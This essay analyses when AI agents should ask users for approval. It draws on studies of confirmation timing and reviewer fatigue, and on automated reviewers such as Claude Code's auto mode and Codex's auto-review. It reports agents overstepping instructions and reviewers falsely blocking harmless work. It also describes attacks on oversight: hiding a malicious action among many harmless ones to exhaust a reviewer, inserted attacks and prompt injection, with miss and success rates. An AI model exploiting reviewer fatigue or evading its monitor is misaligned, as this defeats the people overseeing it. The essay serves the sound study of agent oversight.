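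The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants corrected the agent in 33 of the 40 trials, usually in the same way. They checked the result. If it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

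### The expected time until the task is right

Suppose an agent's plan has *N* steps and the user has verified everything up to step *i*. The agent can stop for a check after any later step *j*. Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time from there to a correct finish as

*T*[*i*, *j*] = confirm(*j*) + *P*(no error) · *B*[*j*] + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) · (diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *B*[*m* − 1]),

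where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *B*[*j*] is the expected time for the rest of the task if the agent chooses the best next check.

The first term is the time the user takes to look at the result after step *j*. The second term covers the case where every step since the last check went well and only the rest of the task remains. The probability of this case is the product of those steps' success rates. The sum covers the cases where a step went wrong. For example, if the last verified step was 3, the check comes after step 7, and the first error was at step 5, the user inspects steps 4 and 5 and corrects step 5. The agent then redoes steps 5 to 7. The user has now verified only the first four steps, so the remaining time is *B*[4].

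A computer can solve this by starting at the last step, where *B*[*N*] is zero, and working backwards. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time when they choose the checks, because every error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it. The formula also omits the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

### A task with two steps

A two-step task shows why the best schedule depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose we ignore the correction time, every other time in the formula is 1 unit, and each step succeeds with probability *p*.

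Start with the second step, when the user has already verified the first. The check costs 1. If the step failed, the user spends 1 unit on diagnosis, the agent spends 1 on redoing it, and the user has to check again. The expected cost *a* is therefore

*a* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(2 + *a*), which gives *a* = (3 − 2*p*) / *p*.

At *p* = 0.9, *a* is 1.33. Checking after each step incurs this cost twice, for a total of 2.67.

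With a single check at the end, the first error may be in either step. If it is in the first, the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the whole task needs checking again. If it is in the second, the user inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and only the second step still needs checking. The expected cost *E* is

*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)(3 + *E*) + *p*(1 − *p*)(3 + *a*).

At *p* = 0.9 this becomes *E* = 1.69 + 0.1*E*, so *E* is about 1.88, and the single check has the lower total. At *p* = 0.5, *a* is 4 and checking after each step gives a total of 8. For the single check, *E* = 4.25 + 0.5*E*, so *E* is 8.5, which is higher. The two totals are equal when *p* is about 0.62.

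These totals assume that the agent keeps the same policy after an error. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the agent can switch to the better policy at that point. This reduces the higher total to 2.59 at 90 percent success and 8.25 at 50 percent, but it doesn't change which policy is better.

For longer tasks with rare errors, a rough approximation to the best number of steps between checks is

√(2 × confirmation time / (error rate × (diagnosis time + redo time))).

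With 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one, this gives about 4 steps between checks at a 9 percent error rate and 12 at 1 percent. The error rate has to fall to a quarter of its value for the user to check half as often. In Zhou and colleagues' exact calculation for a 16-step image-editing task, the number of checks also fell sharply as reliability rose, from one after nearly every step at success rates of 70 percent or lower to a single check at the end at 99 percent.

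The number of checks seems to matter more than their positions when all steps are equally reliable. In simulations, three tasks took only slightly longer with randomly placed checks than with the model's schedule, if the number of checks was about the same. Position matters more when errors cluster. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a task less reliable, the best schedule put more of its checks there.

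### Timing 48 people

The main study compared the model's schedule with a single final check. Participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. Each participant did every kind of task under both schedules. The two versions of each task had different content but an error at the same point. Zhou and colleagues varied the order of the tasks and schedules so that practice would not favour either schedule.

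Tasks took an average of 264.70 seconds with a final check and 228.86 seconds with the model's checks, a saving of 13.54 percent. The saving was 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for Overcooked and 7 percent for image editing. (The averages for the three tasks imply overall times of about 273 and 235 seconds, which differ slightly from the reported times but give a similar saving.) Participants also spent 38 percent less time on each confirmation because they had fewer steps to consider.

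Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors. The checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. This is because an early mistake leaves more work to redo, and the final check would soon catch a late one anyway.

Afterwards, 81 percent of the 48 participants preferred the model's checks to a single check at the end, and 77 percent disagreed that the model's checks disrupted their work. Participants didn't compare the model's schedule with a simpler rule, such as checking every four steps, so the result doesn't show which of those they would prefer.

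Some confirmation therefore saves more time than it takes, at least when agents make frequent mistakes. Per-step success rates of 87.5 to 93 percent imply that only about a third of runs would finish without an error. The study had errors in a larger share of runs, and its timing comparison appears to use only runs with an error, since each participant's one error-free run was separate from the six paired ones. If a third of runs had no error, and checks added as much time to them as to runs with a late error, the average saving would be about 7.5 percent. However, real runs can contain several errors, and checks might save more time in those.

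The saving is also mostly in the agent's working time, which made up 78 percent of the total time. Participants spent an average of 22 seconds per task on diagnosis, so the 17 percent reduction in diagnosis time that Zhou and colleagues report is only about four seconds. Most of the remaining saving came from the agent redoing less work, and participants spent more time on confirmations overall. If users could do something else while the agent worked, the checks may have taken more of their attention than they saved.

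It is unclear how much of that working time participants sat through. Seven tasks at the average time would take almost half an hour, but sessions lasted about 15 minutes. Participants were also at the screen whenever a check came up, unlike the Copilot users who often took minutes to reply. If a user were away for five minutes when a check appeared, the delay would cancel the time saved on eight such tasks.

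### Mistakes that nobody can redo or notice

Zhou and colleagues' formula assumes that the agent can redo any step. Their checks come after the steps they cover, which works for an item in a shopping cart but not for an email already sent to the wrong person. A check on an irreversible action has to come before it. The formula would also give a reliable agent few checks even if one of its steps could delete a customer database, because it measures every mistake in seconds of repeated work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can cause financial loss or permanent damage, and suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

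The formula also assumes that users notice every error when they check. Even in the small first study, where participants were looking for mistakes, they failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that the result was wrong but could not find where the problem began. A missed error does further damage in this scheme because the user treats everything before a successful check as correct and won't look there again.

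### When a possible loss justifies a question

The earlier rule for when asking pays for itself, which is not part of Zhou and colleagues' model, can cover both irreversible loss and missed errors if *L* stands for the whole loss from a bad action and not just the cost of repair. With *p* again the chance that an action is bad, *d* the detection rate and *c* the cost of asking, and leaving aside wrongly refused actions for the moment, the agent should ask only if

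*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is bad, and each question takes twenty seconds of a user's time. If that time is worth $60 an hour, asking costs about $0.33. For a user who detects 90 percent of bad actions, asking is worthwhile when a bad action would cause a loss of more than about $370, or six hours of the user's time. For a user who detects only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the loss must exceed about $2,450, or a full week's work. Asking the second user could still be worthwhile before the agent deletes a customer database, but not before it discards a day's work.

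These thresholds depend on which drawbacks of asking are counted. Twenty seconds covers the reply but not the time a person needs to get back to other work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of the timing of agents' questions, reports that earlier experiments measured this recovery time and found that when people are interrupted affects how well they do their tasks. Users may also refuse harmless actions. The table adds each of these drawbacks separately, using invented figures.

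| Cost of a request | Loss needed at 90% detection | Loss needed at 13.6% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty seconds to answer | $370 | $2,450 |
| Twenty seconds, plus a minute to return to other work | $1,480 | $9,800 |
| Twenty seconds, plus ten minutes lost whenever the user wrongly refuses (1% of harmless actions) | $480 | $3,190 |

The odds of a bad action matter just as much. If 1 action in 100 is bad instead of 1 in 1,000, every loss in the first two rows falls by a factor of ten. The rule also leaves out option value and requires someone to put a price on the loss, which is hard to do for a leaked medical record.

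The same reasoning applies to questions about what the user wants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates how much each possible answer would improve its decision and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. One alternative asked whenever the agent's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of how much was at stake. An agent that is 90 percent sure should perhaps guess in a guessing game but ask another question before choosing a diagnosis.

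*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a similar framework, states formally that a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are. A user who approves everything by habit does change what the agent may do. But *d* is then zero, so the request prevents no loss, however large the possible damage.

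### How one request lowers the value of the next

The rule treats each question separately, but questions draw on the same attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who starts out perfectly reliable and tires after a certain number of requests. If the reviewer has already answered *n* requests and can handle *C* before tiring, the detection rate is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*)).

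With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, 60 percent after 45 requests, and 20 percent after 65 or more. Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and sent the actions that scored above a chosen threshold to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
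|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions to a reviewer can let more dangerous ones through, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before a later dangerous action arrives. Even a tired reviewer still catches some dangerous actions that would otherwise go unchecked. At the safest setting, the guard lets some dangerous actions through without review but leaves the reviewer fresher for the others.

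These results come from a model, not from observations of people. As Turan says, the pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The effect sizes are also specific to his test, because he chose difficult examples and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the labels. The model includes no breaks, so a tired reviewer never recovers.

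Fatigue raises the threshold for asking because each request makes the user less likely to catch a bad action later. Suppose the user has reached capacity and 20 more requests will follow, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2,000 loss. The expected loss from each is $2 if nobody checks. By Turan's assumption, one extra request now lowers the detection rate for each of the 20 by 2 percentage points, which adds $0.04 to the expected loss from each and $0.80 in total. That is more than twice the $0.33 cost of answering the request. If the user would still detect 90 percent of bad actions, including the added $0.80 raises the loss needed to justify asking from $370 to about $1,260.

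The real effect may be smaller. In the statistical model of Vance and colleagues' phone experiment, the share of risky apps that students rejected fell by about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points with each warning of the same design. At those rates, the extra request would cost $0.12 to $0.27 through missed detection later, slightly less than the value of the time spent answering it. But those students saw only a few warnings a day. Nobody has yet measured the decline for people who answer dozens of requests a day from an agent doing their own work.

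An employer could look for signs that people are approving actions without reviewing them carefully, without planting dangerous commands to test them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or no longer take extra time over complicated actions. Faster reviews could also mean that people have learned what to look for, so these signs are weaker evidence than a reviewer missing a known error.

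Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action in a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, a stream of 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval. When the guard sent 26 percent, the attack always failed in streams shorter than about 100 actions. At 250 actions, it succeeded about 80 percent of the time even under this policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks.

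### Several agents and one person

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent can delay the others, even if the person never tires. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the user checks in every half hour and answers one question each time, the second agent waits an extra half hour. That delay is avoidable if the first agent could have found its answer in old reports.

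In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the user or work on other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then succeeds 25 percent of the time, but after two failures the next has only a 10 percent chance. The agent should eventually stop searching and ask. An agent with other work to do sometimes benefits from asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. If it finds the answer before the user replies, it can withdraw the question.

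Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that looks at each task separately can always choose the best question to answer next. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 invented sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model accounts for queues but not for user fatigue, because it assumes that the user's answers are always correct and that the hundredth question is no harder to answer well than the first.

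A simpler way to ration attention is to limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight language models on simulated customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers measured the user's effort as one unit per question, plus up to two more if another language model judged the question hard to read or not worth asking. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75 percent of the time about which took more effort.

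Limiting agents to one to three questions reduced the demand on user attention by 36 to 73 percent and preserved 86 to 94 percent of the task score. Just telling them to ask sparingly reduced the average demand much less, from 29.5 to 24.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.7 under the limits. But it also lowered the task score less, from 49.4 to 47.0, compared with 44.7 under the limits. Which policy is better depends on how much the user values uninterrupted time.

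These results provide little evidence about how many confirmation requests an agent can safely drop, because Zhang and colleagues simulated the users and limited only optional questions, exempting confirmations that a task's rules required. For a cautious agent, their most useful finding may be that extra computation can reduce the demand on users' attention. When the agents checked each question against a record of what the user had already told them, that demand fell by a further 13 percent with little loss in task score. The check added an average of 1.8 model calls and about 15,000 tokens per session.

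## Asking only about irreversible actions: how much cost remains

A limit on questions applies equally whether an agent wants to tidy a folder or delete a database. An agent could instead act freely when it can undo the result, and ask only before a step it can't take back. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude classed 0.8 percent of tool calls as irreversible, which would be 4 actions in a run of 500. At twenty seconds a question, asking about all 500 would take 2 hours and 47 minutes of someone's time. Asking about only the 4 would take 80 seconds, less than 1 percent as long.

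But picking out those 4 actions from the other 496 adds overhead of its own. YoloFS, the staged file system described earlier, makes most file changes reversible, so few are left to ask about. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model instead of the user to evaluate the riskier actions.

### Staging with few questions

YoloFS needs no permission for changes inside the project folder, because the user can still discard them. It cannot undo a read, since an agent that has seen a password may already have passed it on, so by default it asks for permission before a command opens files elsewhere in the user's home directory.

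Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The build command looks routine, but a script inside it tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user which file it is trying to read. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access, but the user can still allow it later.

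The user can also turn an answer into a standing rule for a file or folder, and the rule then covers every command that touches it. Rules about commands are harder to reuse. In the tests, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrapped even a simple text replacement in error checks, and its longest command was 330 characters long. A rule that allows only that exact command will rarely apply again, and a rule that allows every command of the same general type would permit almost any edit.

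To count interruptions, Zhong and colleagues gave 112 routine tasks to five set-ups, including Claude Code running on YoloFS. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. A program answered the permission requests and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so a repeated request counted only once.

| Average interruptions per task | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
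|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Through a link to another location | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Most of YoloFS's advantage over ordinary Claude Code came from files inside the project. Outside the project, YoloFS asked almost as often as Claude Code did. Some of those questions were probably unnecessary, because YoloFS also stages changes outside the project and could have undone those changes. A version that asked only before reading sensitive files would interrupt less, but someone would have to specify which files are sensitive.

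Codex averaged the same number of questions using a different method. It runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach, and asks only when a command needs to run outside it. Codex then has to run the command again, which is why it averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 for YoloFS. Its edits inside the project also take effect immediately, so it offers less protection for the same number of questions.

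Zhong and colleagues did not count the final review of staged changes as an interruption. If they had, a user who reviewed the changes after every task would face 1.4 interruptions per task, more than with ordinary Claude Code. Reviewing after every tenth task would lower this to 0.5, but each review would take longer. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands, which may have raised Claude Code's figure, since its built-in tools can read project files without a permission prompt. Results from single operations are also weak evidence about an hour of real work, in which a standing rule prevents more questions and the list of staged changes grows longer.

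### Damage the agent found by itself

Staging can also make a question unnecessary by letting the agent check its own results. In the tests with hidden damage described earlier, Claude Code on YoloFS undid the damage itself in 8 of 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. Codex asked in all 11 because its sandbox interfered, but a user could easily have approved every request, since each showed only the command and no sign of the damage.

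The agent's success did not depend much on whether it could read the code beforehand. It undid the damage in 2 of 3 tasks with a single readable script and in 2 of 3 where the source code was unavailable. In one task without source code, a code checker deleted two files, and the agent restored them because deletion seemed "unusual for a linting tool". The agent accepted the damage when the changes resembled the job it had been given. For example, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged the new contents safe.

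With only 11 tasks, the true rate of self-correction could plausibly be from about 43 to 90 percent. The result also depends on what counts as success. Zhong and colleagues count the 3 tasks with staged damage as harm prevented. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests several ways of approving agents' actions, judges the staged files the agent would hand to the user. By that standard, the score would be 8 out of 11.

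### How Claude Code's auto mode divides the work

Staging works for files, but many of an agent's commands affect servers and outside services. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and the first two run without a check. The first tier includes tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions covered by the user's narrower allow-rules. The second consists of edits inside the project folder, which run unchecked because the user can inspect them later through version control. This works only if the files' earlier contents were saved, which a system like YoloFS would guarantee.

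Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the automated reviewer. A fast filter first outputs a single token, allow or block, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second check uses nearly the same input text as the first, so the service can reuse most of the processing. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve.

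The reviewer's default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and changing shared systems. These overlap with irreversible actions but don't match them exactly. For example, an administrator can reverse a weakened security setting, but may not know that anyone changed it. For some actions, the user isn't asked at all. By August 2026, Anthropic had put sending code or secrets to outside destinations in a category that the reviewer is designed never to approve. A user with a good reason to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

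Anthropic says the checks add a small number of tokens per action. It has stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens, so the company now bears their cost.

### False blocks over 500 actions

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the fast filter blocked 8.5 percent of actions in ordinary employee use, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 percent. At these rates, a run of 500 harmless actions would average over 42 false blocks with the filter alone and two with both checks. Even with both, the run would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false block. If each false block ended the run, fewer than one run in seven would finish.

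What these blocks cost depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a block stops the agent until the user returns, which takes half an hour on average. Two blocks then delay the run by an hour. In auto mode, the agent tries another way instead. If each retry takes thirty seconds, two false blocks cost one minute, and nobody has to do anything. (Both times are invented.)

Auto mode stops to ask a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, and it ends the run if nobody is there to answer. At a false-block rate of 8.5 percent, false blocks alone would reach twenty after about 235 actions, so a typical 500-action run would stop before it was half done. At 0.4 percent, reaching twenty would take about 5,000 actions. But false blocks may come in clusters. If the task requires the action that the reviewer refuses, the next two attempts may be refused for the same reason, which would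 reach the limit of three in a row.

The second check also misses more dangerous actions. The miss rate rose from 6.6 percent to 17 percent, or about 9 of the 52 dangerous actions. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 percent. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second check prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. At thirty seconds per retry, those false blocks would have taken the agent almost seven hours. If a dangerous action could destroy weeks of work, the fast filter alone might be the better choice, although its false blocks would keep stopping the agent to wait for a person.

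### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox let 9,280 run without review. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

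At twenty seconds each, 720 questions take four hours and 3 take one minute. Most of the reduction comes from the sandbox, however, since answering questions about all 10,000 actions would take more than 55 hours. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite Anthropic's comparable report that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's requests by 84 percent. OpenAI's researchers caution that their ratios vary with the task and the configuration, and a project that constantly needs the network would send far more actions for review.

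Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. That is a good measure of convenience but a poor one of accuracy, because users approve many requests without reading them. Some of the other 0.9 percent may be actions they should have refused. The reviewer also refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. That is higher than Anthropic's 83 percent, but Anthropic used real cases, which may be harder.

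According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's requests to operate other apps on the user's computer still go to the user rather than the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, since their own testers misled it.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic has published results from two outside organisations. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen its reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic does not report how many more harmless actions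 the stronger reviewer refused.

The second test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or other material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against the latest Claude models with no approval checks, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with automated review.

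Neither test dealt much with honest mistakes, which matter most for an agent that misjudges what it can undo. *Shall We Approve?* runs auto mode with its own rules but uses another company's agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer. It can therefore measure how well the rules carry over to other models, but not how often Anthropic's reviewer errs.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared human approval with automated review independently of both companies. The 113 participants had no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review each action, and a third set rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for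 each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

The third group came closest to asking only about serious actions. Its members answered an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then usually said yes when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

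So fewer questions don't guarantee more careful answers. The three designs differed in several ways, so having fewer requests may not have caused the weaker protection. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them, although someone who kept the same rules for months would spread that setup time over many more actions.

Yan's totals also imply that the group approving every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, and the automated reviewer about 54 percent. That difference is probably too small to distinguish from chance, but Anthropic measured a much wider gap, between 13.6 and 89 percent. Participants in Yan's study saw only 18 requests, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Under those conditions, people seem to do about as well as a model. Coding agents send far more requests, most of them harmless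 and hard to read.

### The claims about output and harm

Anthropic reports 25 percent more pull requests among business users who use auto mode. If auto mode caused the whole difference, these users had been producing a fifth fewer pull requests under manual approval than they would have in auto mode (1 − 1/1.25 = 20 percent). But Anthropic did not assign the modes at random, and it doesn't say whether it compared these users with colleagues or with their own earlier work. Colleagues who kept manual approval may do slower or riskier work, and a comparison with earlier work would include the effect of any improvement in the models.

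Anthropic's evidence on harm has a different weakness. Flagged sessions were graded from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. The rates of serious unrequested harm given earlier, 2.4 percent in auto mode and 6.3 percent with manual approval, count sessions graded 7 or higher. Anthropic says auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

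These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which contain serious harm. If the system flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6 percent and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Without the number of flagged sessions in each mode, nobody outside the company can rule this out. The figures give some reassurance that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval in ordinary use, but are weak evidence that it is safer.

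### Approving a plan, or only the risky steps

Two other designs are also meant to reduce how often agents ask for approval without giving up human judgement. In a survey of 21 agent products up to April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works, usually one command at a time. A few systems ask about the whole plan instead. Devin, a coding agent, shows the user a plan before it starts and the finished pull request at the end. ACE, a research design, asks for one decision on an outline of the task.

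If a plan has 30 steps and takes two minutes to read, approving it takes a fifth of the time of answering 30 separate questions. Users also reject plans far more often than single requests. But a plan describes actions before the agent knows the details. In the branch example, a plan might show that the agent intends to delete branches on the shared server, and the user could object. The plan could not name the branches, because the agent would not have listed them yet. A user who approved the plan would still need to see that list before the deletion, or the agent would have to rename the branches instead.

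Risk-based prompting asks the user at the moment of action, but only when a system estimates that the risk is high. RTBAS, a research system, stopped every targeted attack in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 percent. Those attacks used planted instructions or tried to obtain private data, so the result may not apply to an agent's own mistakes. Errors in the estimate also matter more than they would with a plan, because the user never sees the steps the system considers safe.

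Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted this kind of screening, though they note that Codex came close by asking only before an action that would leave its sandbox. The finding quickly went out of date, as auto mode and Codex's reviewer now screen actions for risk and send most of the difficult decisions to a model.

Wang and colleagues object to leaving such decisions to models. They argue that some depend on facts the user never wrote down, which no reviewer can infer, however capable. For example, only the user may know that a colleague still needs an old branch. They also point out that whatever misleads the agent may mislead a model that checks it. The first point is hard to dispute, but the user's knowledge helps only if the request shows what is at stake and the user stops to consider it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

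### When checking by hand is still worth the time

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large organisations could choose whether to adopt auto mode. On October 22, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change the next week for the same three plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the version current on November 12, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Manual approval remains the starting mode when Claude Code runs without an interactive session, in programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and in a configuration for American health-privacy rules.

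Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are the systems customers rely on. In its March article, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

A rough calculation shows who should take that advice. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the automated reviewer catches 83 percent of dangerous actions, and a careful person catches 90 percent. In a run of 500 actions, replacing the reviewer with the person prevents an average of 0.035 more dangerous actions and takes 2 hours and 47 minutes of the person's attention. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous action is equivalent to losing about 80 hours of the person's time, or two working weeks. In most work on a programmer's own machine, the harm would be smaller than that.

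Suppose 20 of the 500 actions affect production systems and 1 in 100 of those is dangerous. Checking only these 20 takes less than seven minutes, which is worthwhile if a dangerous action would waste about eight hours or more. Many mistakes in a live database would waste more time than that. The saving disappears if the person checks out of habit. At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, they would let more dangerous actions through than the automated reviewer they replaced, and would still spend the seven minutes.

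## Whether the costs lead users and organisations to switch safeguards off

If frequent approval requests drive users to broad allow-rules or bypass mode, a very cautious agent could leave them less protected than a less cautious one. There is good evidence that users often switch safeguards off. The evidence that they do so because of the burden comes from users' own accounts, not experiments. The argument also assumes that harm follows, but no source cited here gives a rate of harm in bypass mode.

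### How many users have stopped the requests

When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it published June 2026 figures on command-line users of Claude Code.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Had a rule that allows any shell command | 5% (base unclear) |
| Had a rule that is nearly as broad | 43% (base unclear) |
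| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

A typical "nearly as broad" rule allows any command that starts with "python", so the agent can run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 97 percent of rule-writers have a rule that removes almost every check on shell commands. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24 percent of active users have such a rule.

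The 62 percent figure is hard to interpret because it counts someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a code formatter the same as someone who never sees a request. The 25 percent figure is more specific, but it counts sessions, not people. If 10 percent of users always worked in bypass mode and each started three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for all of it. They also may not be choosing bypass mode each time, since a user can make it the default in the settings, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

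### Broad rules in published settings files

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Each file lists what one developer allowed the agent to do in one project. 14.5 percent of the files allowed any Python program, 14.4 percent allowed any program in Node (which runs JavaScript), and 2.6 percent allowed a shell, from which the agent can run anything. 22.2 percent allowed the command that deletes files, with any target. Only 1.1 percent contained any rule forbidding an action.

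At most 31.5 percent of files had a Python, Node or shell rule, and the share was that high only if no file had more than one of them. That is far below 97 percent, so it favours the lower reading of Anthropic's figures. But a developer with several projects has several files. If each file independently had a one in four chance of containing a broad rule, someone with five projects would have a 76 percent chance of at least one such rule. UpGuard also published its figures five months before the period Anthropic describes.

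UpGuard overstates one risk. It found rules for "find", a command that searches for files, in 29 percent of the files, and counts these rules as dangerous because "find" can also run other commands. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) first made the same assumption in *Scanning the Harness*, but removed 62 findings after they found in Claude Code's documentation that a general rule for "find" doesn't cover the options that run other commands or delete files.

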